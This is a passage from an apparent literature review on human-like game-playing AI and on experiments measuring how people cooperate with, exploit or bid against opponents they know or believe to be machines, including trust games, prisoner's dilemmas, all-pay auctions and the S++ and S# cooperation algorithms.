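A small gap means that games are evenly matched, but an ordinary engine with a well-chosen handicap might also produce even games, so the gap doesn't show that the bot plays like a person. The two versions of Allie with search predicted human moves equally well, so tying search to thinking time made Allie stronger but did not make its moves more human-like.

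Players could fill in a survey after each game. Of those who did, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that Allie was enjoyable to play, compared with 27.5% for Maia. Zhang and colleagues don't report assigning players to bots at random, so the differences may partly reflect who played which bot and who chose to respond.

Many of the comments were positive. One player praised Allie for resigning "at the exact time a human would", although another had never got it to resign. Players repeatedly complained that it blundered late in games and sometimes thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. Zhang and colleagues point out that Allie's predictions of human moves become more accurate towards the end of a game. Both could be right, since occasional blunders hardly affect the share of moves it predicts correctly.

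Zhang and colleagues also warn that the players all knew they were facing a bot, which may have influenced what they noticed. One player, rated 2004, found Allie too willing to trade pieces when it was behind, but said they would probably not have suspected anything in a normal game. Zhang and colleagues recommend a test in which players do not know whether their opponent is a person.

### Can strong players spot the machine?

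Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, used recorded chess games to test whether people could tell their system, LLAMIA, from a human player. LLAMIA is a language model that receives a chess engine's internal signals directly. The researchers compared it with a version that receives the engine's advice only as text. Twelve players rated at least 1700, who had passed a screening test for telling people from bots, watched clips of five moves by each side and guessed which player was the machine.

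The players correctly identified LLAMIA 39% of the time and the text version 72% of the time. They most often recognised the text version by its style, for example because it "never played a dubious move". Each player judged only ten clips, and these included games between two people, so the figure for LLAMIA is not clearly different from guessing. The difference between the two versions is more convincing. The clips showed no clock times, so the players could not have noticed odd pauses like those that Allie's opponents noticed.

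Harini and colleagues say that LLAMIA received no training on human moves, but one of its training tasks rewarded it for matching those moves. Its success is therefore not good evidence that a program can learn to play like people without human data.

### Why game developers want style as well as skill

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the video game company Electronic Arts, distinguishes an agent's skill (how efficiently it completes its task) from its style. An opponent with impossibly fast reactions seems unfair rather than challenging, while one that is too easy to beat may suit a beginner but become boring after a few matches. The company also wanted agents that could take an absent player's place in a squad, and agents that could test unfinished games by playing like different kinds of players, such as snipers who wait for a target or explorers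 who avoid fights.

Human-like agents can be useful for testing a game even if no one plays against them. In one unreleased mobile game, agents given only the information a person would have kept trying actions that were not allowed at the time, such as upgrading a building without enough resources. This led the designers to ask people about the same problem and conclude that players needed clearer visual cues.

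Zhao and colleagues relied on designers to judge whether their agents were good opponents, because they could not measure players' engagement before a game's release. Designers know what experience they intended, but they may not notice the same things players do.

### What makes movement look human?

In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues asked 192 people to judge movement in a 3D action game. Each judge watched six pairs of videos of a person and an agent running to the same goal, and said which moved more like a human. The researchers used recordings partly because, when players in earlier experiments had to identify bots during a match, some concentrated on the match and others on identifying the bots.

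Two of the agents had learned only to reach the goal quickly. The median judge could tell them from people in five of six pairs. The third agent also lost points during training for swinging the camera, bumping into walls and moving too slowly, and it could turn in finer steps. The median judge did no better than chance with this agent. All three agents took about twelve seconds to reach the goal, so skill does not explain the difference. The third agent was never trained to imitate people, which shows that removing a few obviously mechanical habits can be enough for an agent to pass as human in a short video.

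Judges most often mentioned how smooth the movement was, followed by whether the player seemed to respond to its surroundings and to have a goal. They did not always agree on what these cues meant. The more accurate judges more often described smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often considered it a sign of a machine. Familiarity with video games did not make judges significantly better at the task.

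In addition, some judges based their answers on how a player controls a character, although Milani and colleagues had asked about how people move in the real world. One judge took a brief bump into a wall as the sign of a player who had looked away from the screen. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) makes the related point that developers will struggle to build a human-like agent if they haven't decided what counts as human-like.

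Researchers can rely less on people's impressions by also comparing the results of play. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024), people watched videos of a team shooting game and ranked the movement of professionals and bots. The researchers also had the bots play 1,430 rounds five times and compared the spread of outcomes with that in professional games. This comparison could reveal, for example, a bot that runs convincingly but always dies in the same place.

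### Do people enjoy human-like opponents more?

Direct evidence on enjoyment comes mostly from small studies. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. In one kind, a language model made plans and a network trained by reinforcement learning carried them out. Nine players chose this agent as the most human-like, and it received the highest average rating for enjoyment. But it also won 25.6% of its games, compared with 13.3% for an agent with hand-written rules and 1.1% for one that used reinforcement learning alone, so players may have enjoyed it just because it was a stronger opponent.

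However, strength does not fully explain which agents seemed human. Five people chose the agent that hardly ever won, and only one chose the agent with hand-written rules. Players said an agent felt more human when it seemed to adapt to them.

*Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) describes opponents in a strategy game that imitate the person they are playing. They copied how players moved units quite well, but how players attacked less accurately. Players were slightly more satisfied with these opponents than with the usual ones, but they rated both highly, which left little room for improvement. Because the opponents were imperfect copies of the players themselves, this doesn't show whether people would enjoy facing a convincing imitation of someone else.

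*Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined 25 comparisons from nine experiments on whether people enjoy playing against other people more than against computers. It found an average advantage of 0.63 standard deviations for human opponents. If responses follow a bell curve, someone facing a human will report more enjoyment than someone facing a computer about 67% of the time. The measures included questionnaires, heart rate and facial muscle activity. Most of the experiments measured motivation, for which the advantage was smaller, at 0.44 standard deviations.

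Ito attributes the difference to people's knowledge of what they are playing. But 15 of the comparisons came from three experiments in which participants played real people in one condition and computers in the other, so the opponents may also have played differently. The advantage ranged from 0.24 to 2.5 standard deviations in these experiments, and from about zero to 1.1 in the other six, which gave at least some participants a false description of their opponent. The two groups of experiments used different measures, so they are not strictly comparable, but the average of 0.63 probably includes some effect of how the opponents played.

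None of the nine experiments compared a human-like program with a less human-like one. If simply being told that their opponent is a machine makes people enjoy a game less, more human-like play may not fully make up for it.

### Do people learn more from them?

Developers often promote human-like chess bots as practice partners, but no controlled test appears to have measured whether people improve more by playing them. The benefit is plausible because practising against typical human mistakes should teach players to punish the mistakes that real opponents make, whereas a weakened engine may give away a queen for no reason.

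The closest evidence comes from *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), which finds that Lichess players who used AI to analyse their losses to bots later played more accurately, including against people. This finding comes from a random sample of 3,000 players who had played at least one bot. Players chose whether to analyse their losses, so those who did may already have been keener to improve. The study also did not compare human-like bots with other kinds.

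A chess site could test the idea by randomly assigning volunteers to practise for several months against either a human-like bot or a weakened engine, then comparing how their ratings against people change. The two bots would need to win about equally often, because otherwise any difference in learning might come from their difference in strength.

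## Experiments on how people treat opponents they know to be machines

Jung and Hoey assume that people behave differently once they know they are playing a machine. The 1996 experiment they cite, by Kiesler, Sproull and Waters, supports this only in part. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a computer, and in some rounds they could discuss their choices beforehand. After the first discussion, most participants proposed cooperating. They kept their promises to a text-only computer as often as they did to a person, but less often to a computer designed to seem more human. The experiment didn't test human-like play, because that computer resembled a person in its presentation rather than its moves. But it suggests that making a machine more like a person in one respect won't necessarily make people treat it like one.

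A later experiment of this type found even less difference in how participants treated people and machines. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and followed through when their partner did the same, whether human or AI.

### Ninety experiments with computer players

Economists have used computer players in experiments for more than fifty years, mostly to control what a participant's opponents do. March (2019) reviewed 90 such experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. He concludes that people often behave differently when computers replace human opponents, that they generally act more selfishly and more rationally, and that they often learn to exploit the computers, though some programs outperform human players.

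Much of the evidence for selfishness comes from public goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to contribute to a shared project. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing. In one series of experiments, computers replaced the other players and repeated contributions that people had made in an earlier session. Participants contributed about half as much as people do in groups of humans.

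People who contribute less to computers aren't necessarily treating them badly. A contribution to a group of computers usually benefits no other participant, and it can't persuade computers with fixed choices to give more later, so acting more selfishly here is much the same as acting more rationally. Researchers therefore usually attribute the half of contributions that remains to confusion about the game, and the half that disappears to social motives such as altruism and reciprocity.

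In other experiments, people acted more rationally because they no longer had to guess what irrational opponents might do. Participants in experimental asset markets often bid prices up far above what the asset will pay out, and prices later crash. In one study, each participant traded only with computers they knew would follow the equilibrium strategy, and mispricing fell by half.

Experiments support the theory section's point that an adaptive opponent can beat an agent with predictable habits in matching pennies. In zero-sum games repeated a hundred times or more, participants learned to exploit computers that departed from equilibrium play, and even fairly sophisticated learning algorithms, although the researchers had told them little about how the programs worked.

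People could exploit some programs but not others. In a simulated market with a few competing firms, they outperformed several simple learning programs, including one based on fictitious play, which predicts an opponent's next choice from past ones and plays the best response. However, they could not beat a simple program based on imitation. In markets where buyers and sellers continuously post and accept offers, sophisticated trading programs outperformed people.

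### Which responses differ, and by how much

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) calculated average effects for 23 types of response, which March did not do. They found 162 suitable studies and combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. The studies covered chatbots, robots and virtual characters as well as opponents in games. All of them compared a human partner with an artificial one that performed the task equally well.

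The table shows some of the differences in standard deviations. A negative figure means that people showed less of the response with a machine.

| Response | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
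| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |

If responses follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations means that someone with a human partner will behave more prosocially than someone with a machine partner about 68% of the time. For strategic choices, the figure is 52%, barely more than chance.

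The lack of a clear difference in strategic choices seems to contradict March, but the category is broad. It covers choices driven by self-interest, fairness or intuition, in games where these motives may favour different actions, so real changes could cancel out. The estimate for prosocial behaviour is more consistent across studies, although there were only nine.

In six studies where the partners had opposing interests, people were more satisfied with a machine than with a human, by 0.49 standard deviations. Ito's review, described in the previous section, found that people enjoyed human opponents more. Zhou and colleagues analysed enjoyment separately and found no significant difference, but with only seven studies they couldn't rule out a modest one.

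### People expect machines to cooperate, then exploit them

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they are more willing to take advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments to find out which. They recruited participants through an American online labour market to play a single round for money against either a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game and role. In the first experiments, participants read that it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

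In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or continue. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The other three games have simultaneous moves:

- The prisoner's dilemma uses the same payoffs as the Trust game. Mutual cooperation earns 70 each, mutual defection earns 30 each, and a lone defector gets 100 while the other player gets nothing.
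- In Chicken, mutual defection earns nothing, so a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate.
- In this version of the Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns 100 by cooperating and only 50 by defecting.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
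| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as people would, but they cooperated significantly less with the AI when they could gain by exploiting it. The result for the second player in the Trust game is by far the strongest. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are significant in the one-sided tests that Karpus and colleagues used, but would just miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests.

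The Stag Hunt helps rule out another explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. Someone who expected the AI to cooperate could have finished ahead of it by defecting and giving up 50 points, but few people did.

In the Trust game, the first player may continue out of self-interest, hoping for 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the second player takes a risk that can benefit only the first player. The first player then chooses between an equal split and taking everything. When the second player had taken the risk, 43% of first players shared equally with a human and 22% with an AI.

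These results count against the idea that people will treat a human-like agent as they would treat a person. The AI cooperated at human rates, but human-like play stopped being a good strategy once people knew they were playing a machine. In the Trust game, the first player gains by continuing only if more than 30/70, or 43%, of second players share. When both players were people, 75% of second players shared, so continuing earned the first player about 53 points on average. When the AI played first, only 34% shared, so continuing earned it about 24 points, less than the 30 it would have earned by stopping at once.

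Exploiting a machine harms nobody if its points are worthless to it. Karpus and colleagues addressed this by repeating the Trust game with 422 more participants and telling half of them that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. Both groups remained keen to exploit the AI, though people may care less about an unnamed institution than about a particular person.

### The gap was much smaller in Japan

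In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan in 2021, using translated instructions and similar payments. They compared the results with the earlier American ones.

| | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | United States, with a human | United States, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player cooperated | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
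| Prisoner's dilemma, player cooperated | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Neither difference within Japan was statistically significant. In the Trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States (*p* = 0.006). At the Japanese rate of sharing, continuing would earn the AI about 39 points, so the AI would benefit from copying human trust there.

The study doesn't show that Japanese people treat machines and humans exactly alike. Among second players in the Trust game and people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, taken together, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. If a gap of that size exists in Japan, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the two countries was also not significant among people who expected cooperation.

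After each game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI reported an average guilt of 0.7, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a person. Japanese participants reported an average of 2.5 after exploiting an AI, and about the same after exploiting a person. The difference in guilt might explain the difference in behaviour, but the researchers did not manipulate guilt, and the two samples may have differed in ways other than culture.

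### When ChatGPT decides for a real person

Machines in everyday life often act for someone who will gain or lose from the result. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, with 2,905 participants in five games. In each pair, ChatGPT could make one participant's decision, but that participant still received the payoff. In the versions where ChatGPT's use was disclosed, the other participant made two decisions, one in case the partner chose and one in case ChatGPT did.

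| Decision | When a human decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in a Trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

People also returned less to a partner who had trusted them and offered about 6% less when dividing money. All of these differences were statistically significant.

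The fall in coordination matters for the convention problem discussed in the theory section. Participants became less predictable when they had to match ChatGPT, so even if an agent has learned a human convention, people may stop following it once they know they are dealing with a machine.

Many of these effects are smaller than the 41-point gap in the American Trust game, possibly because a real person stood to lose. In their comparison of Japan and the United States, Karpus and colleagues mention research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings determined another person's pay. However, asking the same person to decide once for a human and once for ChatGPT may itself encourage them to treat the two differently, so the results may overstate the gap.

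Making ChatGPT act more like the person it represented did not help. In some versions of the experiment, participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and everyone knew that ChatGPT's decisions reflected the answers. An index of how people's choices affected payoffs averaged 0.66 with personalisation and 0.65 without it.

When participants did not know whether their partner or ChatGPT had made the decision, the index was 0.71, about the same as the 0.69 for decisions involving a known human. Participants expected others to delegate, and people did delegate about 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT. If participants had averaged their treatment of humans and ChatGPT, weighted by that rate, the index would have been about 0.67. They seem to have treated the unknown decision-maker as if it were human.

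Dvorak and colleagues also asked 647 people to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. They could do so only when they also saw written justifications. Yet people responded less generously when they knew that ChatGPT was making the decisions.

### The guessing game: what do people think a machine will do?

In the guessing game described earlier, players try to come closest to a fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and people pick numbers from 0 to 100 at random, the average will be about 50, so a good guess in a large group is 33. If everyone works that out, 22 is better, then 15, and so on down to the equilibrium of 0. How low a player should go depends on how low they expect the others to go, so their guess reveals what they believe about their opponents.

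Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game with a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models (*p* = 0.004). The share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%.

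Eleven students picked 0 against the models. Six explained that the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would split the prize. The second explanation is surprising because the prize is a fixed total of £3, so the players can't gain as a group by cooperating.

The students were wrong about these models, since Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 both picked 50. The mistake was harmless because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50. For example, if the student picks 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Some newer models guess much lower than people, as the simulation section described, so the students' belief would be more accurate now.

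The games against people always came first, so some students may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In one session, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.153). The increase in guesses of zero remains but is only suggestive (*p* = 0.066).

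How people treat a machine seems to depend on what they believe about it. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and trusted it less. Expecting a cooperative machine can have the opposite effect. March describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which participants had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. They cooperated more than participants in sessions without computers, presumably because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation.

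### Guilt, expectations and retaliation

In the Trust game, the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so beliefs about what the machine will do can't explain why so many Americans exploited it. The difference of 41 percentage points must come from how people feel about taking the money, or from what they think they owe a machine.

Weaker guilt is a plausible explanation for why people exploited the AI more often. Only a quarter of second players exploited a human, whereas two thirds exploited the AI. If guilt discourages people from exploiting a partner, those who exploited a human should be the ones least prone to it. They still reported more guilt than those who exploited the AI, which makes the explanation more convincing. But people rated their feelings after learning the result, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

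Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may also feel less need to reciprocate when a machine cooperates. They may see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, but a machine's as merely what its designers programmed it to do. If so, an agent would gain little by copying human generosity more accurately, because the generosity would still come from a machine.

Players can fear retaliation only if they will meet again. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, using an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with humans in single rounds, but less likely to in repeated games. They were also more likely to defect against the agent when they expected it to cooperate. These results fit the idea that people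 worry less about how a machine will respond, although the equal cooperation in single rounds conflicts with the American results.

*The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* gives more direct, though informal, evidence. People played about 50 rounds with a human or a computer and cooperated more with the human. In interviews afterwards, some said they could influence a person's decisions but not the computer's, which they thought were random. In fact, the computer followed tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds.

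That misunderstanding could lose players points. With the payoffs from the first section, defecting gains 1 point in the current round. If the partner copies the player's last move in 80% of rounds, defecting also makes the partner 80 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round, which loses the player 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points on average. Cooperating is therefore the better choice in every round but the last, even for someone who feels no guilt about exploiting a computer.

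Communication may help people see that a machine responds to them. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people could chat with GPT-5.2 before playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and cooperation was high. The figures for human pairs came from an earlier experiment, so the comparison is less reliable than if people had been randomly assigned to human or machine partners.

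### Did the machines also play differently?

People cooperate less when they know their opponent is a machine. Researchers call this drop the machine penalty, as in the title of *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. To measure it, they have to separate the effect of what people are told about their opponent from the effect of how the machine plays.

In single-round games with simultaneous moves, people choose before they see what the opponent does, so the opponent's move can't affect their choice. They may still expect a machine to play differently, so Karpus and colleagues asked participants to predict what their opponent would do. In the Trust game, the second player sees the first player's move, but that move is the same whether a human or an AI makes it.

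Repeated games are harder to interpret. Suppose two people cooperate 60% of the time when they play each other, but a person cooperates 45% of the time with a program that defects in half the rounds. The person might be prejudiced against machines, or might cooperate less with anyone who defected that often. March reports that in early prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperated more when the computer cooperated more, and that they cooperated more with tit-for-tat programs than with other people. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) tested one algorithm that mimicked people and another that maximised profit, and likewise found that people's cooperation depended on the opponent's strategy as well as its type.

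The same problem affects experiments on markets. Human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would gain from the purchase, which discourages sellers from overcharging. Computer buyers in these experiments usually accept any price below the item's value to them. So a seller who charges computers more may just be responding sensibly to this difference.

March left out experiments that deceived participants, so people in the studies he reviewed knew when they were playing computers. In the public good experiments, the computers repeated people's contributions, which kept the opponents' play human. Most studies in the review, however, were not designed to separate the effect of knowing that an opponent is a computer from the effect of how it plays.

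## Experiments that separate how an opponent plays from what people are told about it

An opponent effect comes from how a machine plays, so another program might not produce it. An information effect comes from what people are told about the opponent, which whoever runs the game can change without changing the program.

In the previous section's example, people cooperated 60% of the time with each other and 45% of the time with a program. Testing two more combinations of partner and description would show how much of that 15-point drop comes from the description and how much from the program's play. In the invented numbers below, the description accounts for 10 points and the play for 5.

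| | Faces a person | Faces a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads "your partner is a person"** | 60% | 55% |
| **Reads "your partner is a program"** | 50% | 45% |

In two of the four cells, researchers have to lie to participants about their opponent. Many economists refuse to deceive participants, and people who expect lies may stop believing true instructions too. Ferraz and Houf avoided the problem by telling some participants that they had an even chance of facing a human or an AI, which was true whichever one they faced.

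### An auction with a trap

Ferraz and Houf recruited 1,395 people in the UK and formed 1,033 pairs, some of two people and some of a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds of an all-pay auction for a prize of 100 points. Bids rose in steps of 5, and either player could raise at any moment, even when already ahead. Only the player who was behind could concede, and the round ended when that player conceded or did nothing for ten seconds. Both players then paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

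These rules can push the bidding well past the value of the prize. A player who has bid 95 against a leading bid of 100 loses 95 by conceding, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice. The prize was worth only 20 pence. A negative final balance cost participants nothing, so those far below zero had little reason to stop.

One agent, the imitator, learned by behaviour cloning from about 104,000 decisions by 206 human pairs. The other, the optimiser, learned from the same decisions but gave more weight to those that had earned more than usual in similar situations, and its training included a KL penalty for departing from the imitator. "Optimal" describes the aim of this training, and Ferraz and Houf know of no equilibrium solution for the repeated auction. Neither agent learned during play.

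The table shows the number of pairs for each description and opponent. The empty cells are the ones that would have required a lie.

| What participants read | Faced a person | Faced the imitator | Faced the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| A human | 206 | – | – |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| An AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
| A human or the imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
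| A human or the optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| The imitating or the optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
| A human or an AI | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| An AI | – | 55 | 53 |

The main outcome was each pair's closing price, averaged over the 30 rounds. The statistical model starts from 56.2 points, the median price for pairs who read only "an opponent" and faced a person. It then adds one adjustment for each kind of opponent the description mentioned and one for the opponent the participant actually faced. The model assumes that mentioning an opponent has the same effect whether the description presents it as certain or as one of two possibilities.

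### Opposite effects of two descriptions

| | Change in median price, in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Read that the opponent was or might be a human | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | 0.013 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Read that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Faced the imitator | −9.3 | 0.016 |
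| Faced the optimiser | −9.3 | 0.004 |

The model predicts a price of 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8 points for someone who read "a human or an AI trained to play optimally" and faced the optimiser. With the same opponent, the price differs between the human and optimising descriptions by 15.5 points, or 15.5% of the 100-point prize (*p* = 0.002).

Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of a description matters, rather than whether it calls the opponent a human or a machine. The evidence for this is weaker than for the two effects, because they don't report a test of whether results differ between the optimising description and the plain "an AI", and those two estimates are only 5.6 points apart.

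The timing of the sessions is another weakness. Each combination of description and possible opponents ran as a separate session. The 206 pairs who knew for certain they faced a human played before everyone else, because the agents learned from their games. Every session that mentioned the optimising AI took place in the last four days. Sessions with other descriptions also ran on those days, which reduces the problem, but differences between the people who signed up on different days could still explain part of the effects.

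Further analysis suggests that the descriptions changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead. People made about 0.6 more of these raises per round when told they might face a human, and about 0.7 fewer when told they might face an optimising machine. Neither description detectably changed how often or how quickly people responded when they were behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human opponent may bring out a competitive urge to push further ahead, while pushing may seem futile against a machine that plays optimally. They offer this only as an explanation consistent with their data.

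Describing the opponent as human raised prices, even though 61% of the people who had read that their opponent was definitely human guessed after the last round that it had been an AI. Nobody asked them during the auction, so they may have believed the description at first and changed their minds later.

### What the imitator failed to imitate

Human pairs sometimes reached a truce to take turns winning at low prices. If one player bids 5 and the other concedes at once, the winner earns 95 points. Two players who alternated like this for 30 rounds would each earn 1,425 points, or £2.85. If the price instead reaches 50, a loser who stops one step behind pays 45, so the pair pays 95 points for a prize of 100, leaving 5 to share.

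Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs, but in only 5.1% of pairs that included an agent. The imitator had learned from 206 pairs of real people, but both players had finished with positive earnings in only 28 of them. A truce also depends on both players over many rounds, and a model can predict most single decisions well without learning to offer or accept a truce.

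The imitator differed from people in simpler ways too. It typically took 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 seconds for human opponents. It never conceded when it was only one step behind, so a participant could win a round only by raising again while already ahead. The optimiser shared both traits. Against either agent, the median price in the first round was about 75 points, compared with 47 between two people, and it did not fall below the human level until the third or fourth round.

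Participants recognised the agents as machines 90% of the time, but 67% of those who had faced a person also guessed that they had faced an AI, so the 90% figure overstates how obvious the agents were. With equal numbers of human and machine opponents, guesses at these rates would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The two agents also played so alike that the experiment can't show whether people respond differently to human-like and optimal play. The optimiser earned 171 points on average over the 30 rounds and the imitator lost 12, but their medians were similar, at −85 and −102. The optimiser lost points in most of its games, and its higher average came from a minority of very profitable ones. The drop of about 9 points in prices is best read as the effect of these two programs, neither of which played much like a person.

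The result for the imitating description is more useful for Jung and Hoey's argument. People who read that their opponent was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans bid much as they did after reading nothing about it. The word "human" increased bids but this description did not, so telling people that a machine is human-like apparently doesn't make them compete with it as they would with a person.

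### Replaying human bids under another name

An earlier experiment kept the opponent's play constant by recording it. Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015), in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal*, had 72 students bid against each other in 30 first-price auctions with three bidders each. A week later, 48 other students bid in the same auctions against computer bidders that repeated the first group's bids. Replaying bids works here because they are sealed, so nobody reacts to anyone else's bid during an auction. In a live auction like Ferraz and Houf's, a recording could not respond to what the participant did.

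Students bid about 3 units less against the computers (*p* = 0.002) when the item was worth at least 60 units to them. For comparison, the equilibrium bid for an item worth 80 units is 56.7. The effect is in the same direction as in the later experiment, where the prospect of a human opponent raised prices.

Just before bidding, students' heart rates were 3.9% above resting level against people and 1.8% above it against computers. But being calmer doesn't explain why students bid less against computers. Among students who faced people, those with a faster pulse bid slightly less, so the smaller rise against computers should have gone with bids about a quarter of a unit higher. The computers also had no use for money and no feelings about losing, so some students may have cared less about beating them.

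### Programs that do better while people take them for human

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) examined whether a program could build cooperation with people over many rounds. They first compared 25 existing algorithms in a large set of two-player games. The most consistent was S++, which switches among a collection of strategies. Some of these propose a fair split and punish a partner who departs from it, and one guarantees a minimum payoff.

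S++ chooses among its strategies using a target payoff. It considers only strategies that could reach the target, follows one of them for *m* rounds, then updates the target:

new target = λ^*m* × old target + (1 − λ^*m*) × average payoff over those rounds,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and λ is 0.9. After five rounds of mutual defection, a target of 3 falls to 0.59 × 3 + 0.41 × 1 = 2.18. A lower target makes the program settle for less, so it becomes less likely to keep trying for mutual cooperation.

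With people, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people cooperated no more often with each other. Crandall and colleagues then let players choose from a fixed list of messages before each round, and built S#, a version of S++ that could send and respond to these messages. In the final study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or the program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants thought S# was human about as often as they thought a human partner was.

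S# got these results without copying people. It sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. It generally kept its promises and seldom stopped cooperating once cooperation was established, while many people were less reliable in both respects. Two copies of S# cooperated far more than two people did. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well if they had been equally honest and loyal.

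Since the study hid everyone's identity, it couldn't show whether S# would have done as well if people had known it was a program. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with S++, which sends no messages. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or the program, and about half were misinformed about which it was.

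Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% with other people, mostly because cooperation between people declined over the game and cooperation with the program did not. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a program, whether or not it was. They cooperated more with the program than with a real person when they thought it was human. When they knew it was a program, they cooperated less with it for most of the game, and the rates evened out only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

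The belief had no detectable effect on people's first move. An effect appeared from the second round on, even when partners had made the same moves, so the belief seems to have affected how people responded to their partner's moves more than their initial goodwill.

People defected more when they knew they were playing a program, so the program's target payoff fell faster. What people were told therefore changed how the program played, which presumably made them cooperate even less. In a long game with a learning program, an information effect can create an opponent effect. Ferraz and Houf's agents could not change in this way because they didn't learn.

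Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy that did not involve deception. They told another 190 people that their partner was a program and that people tend to do better if they treat it as they would a human. These participants cooperated no more than those who did not get this advice.

### People who pass for machines

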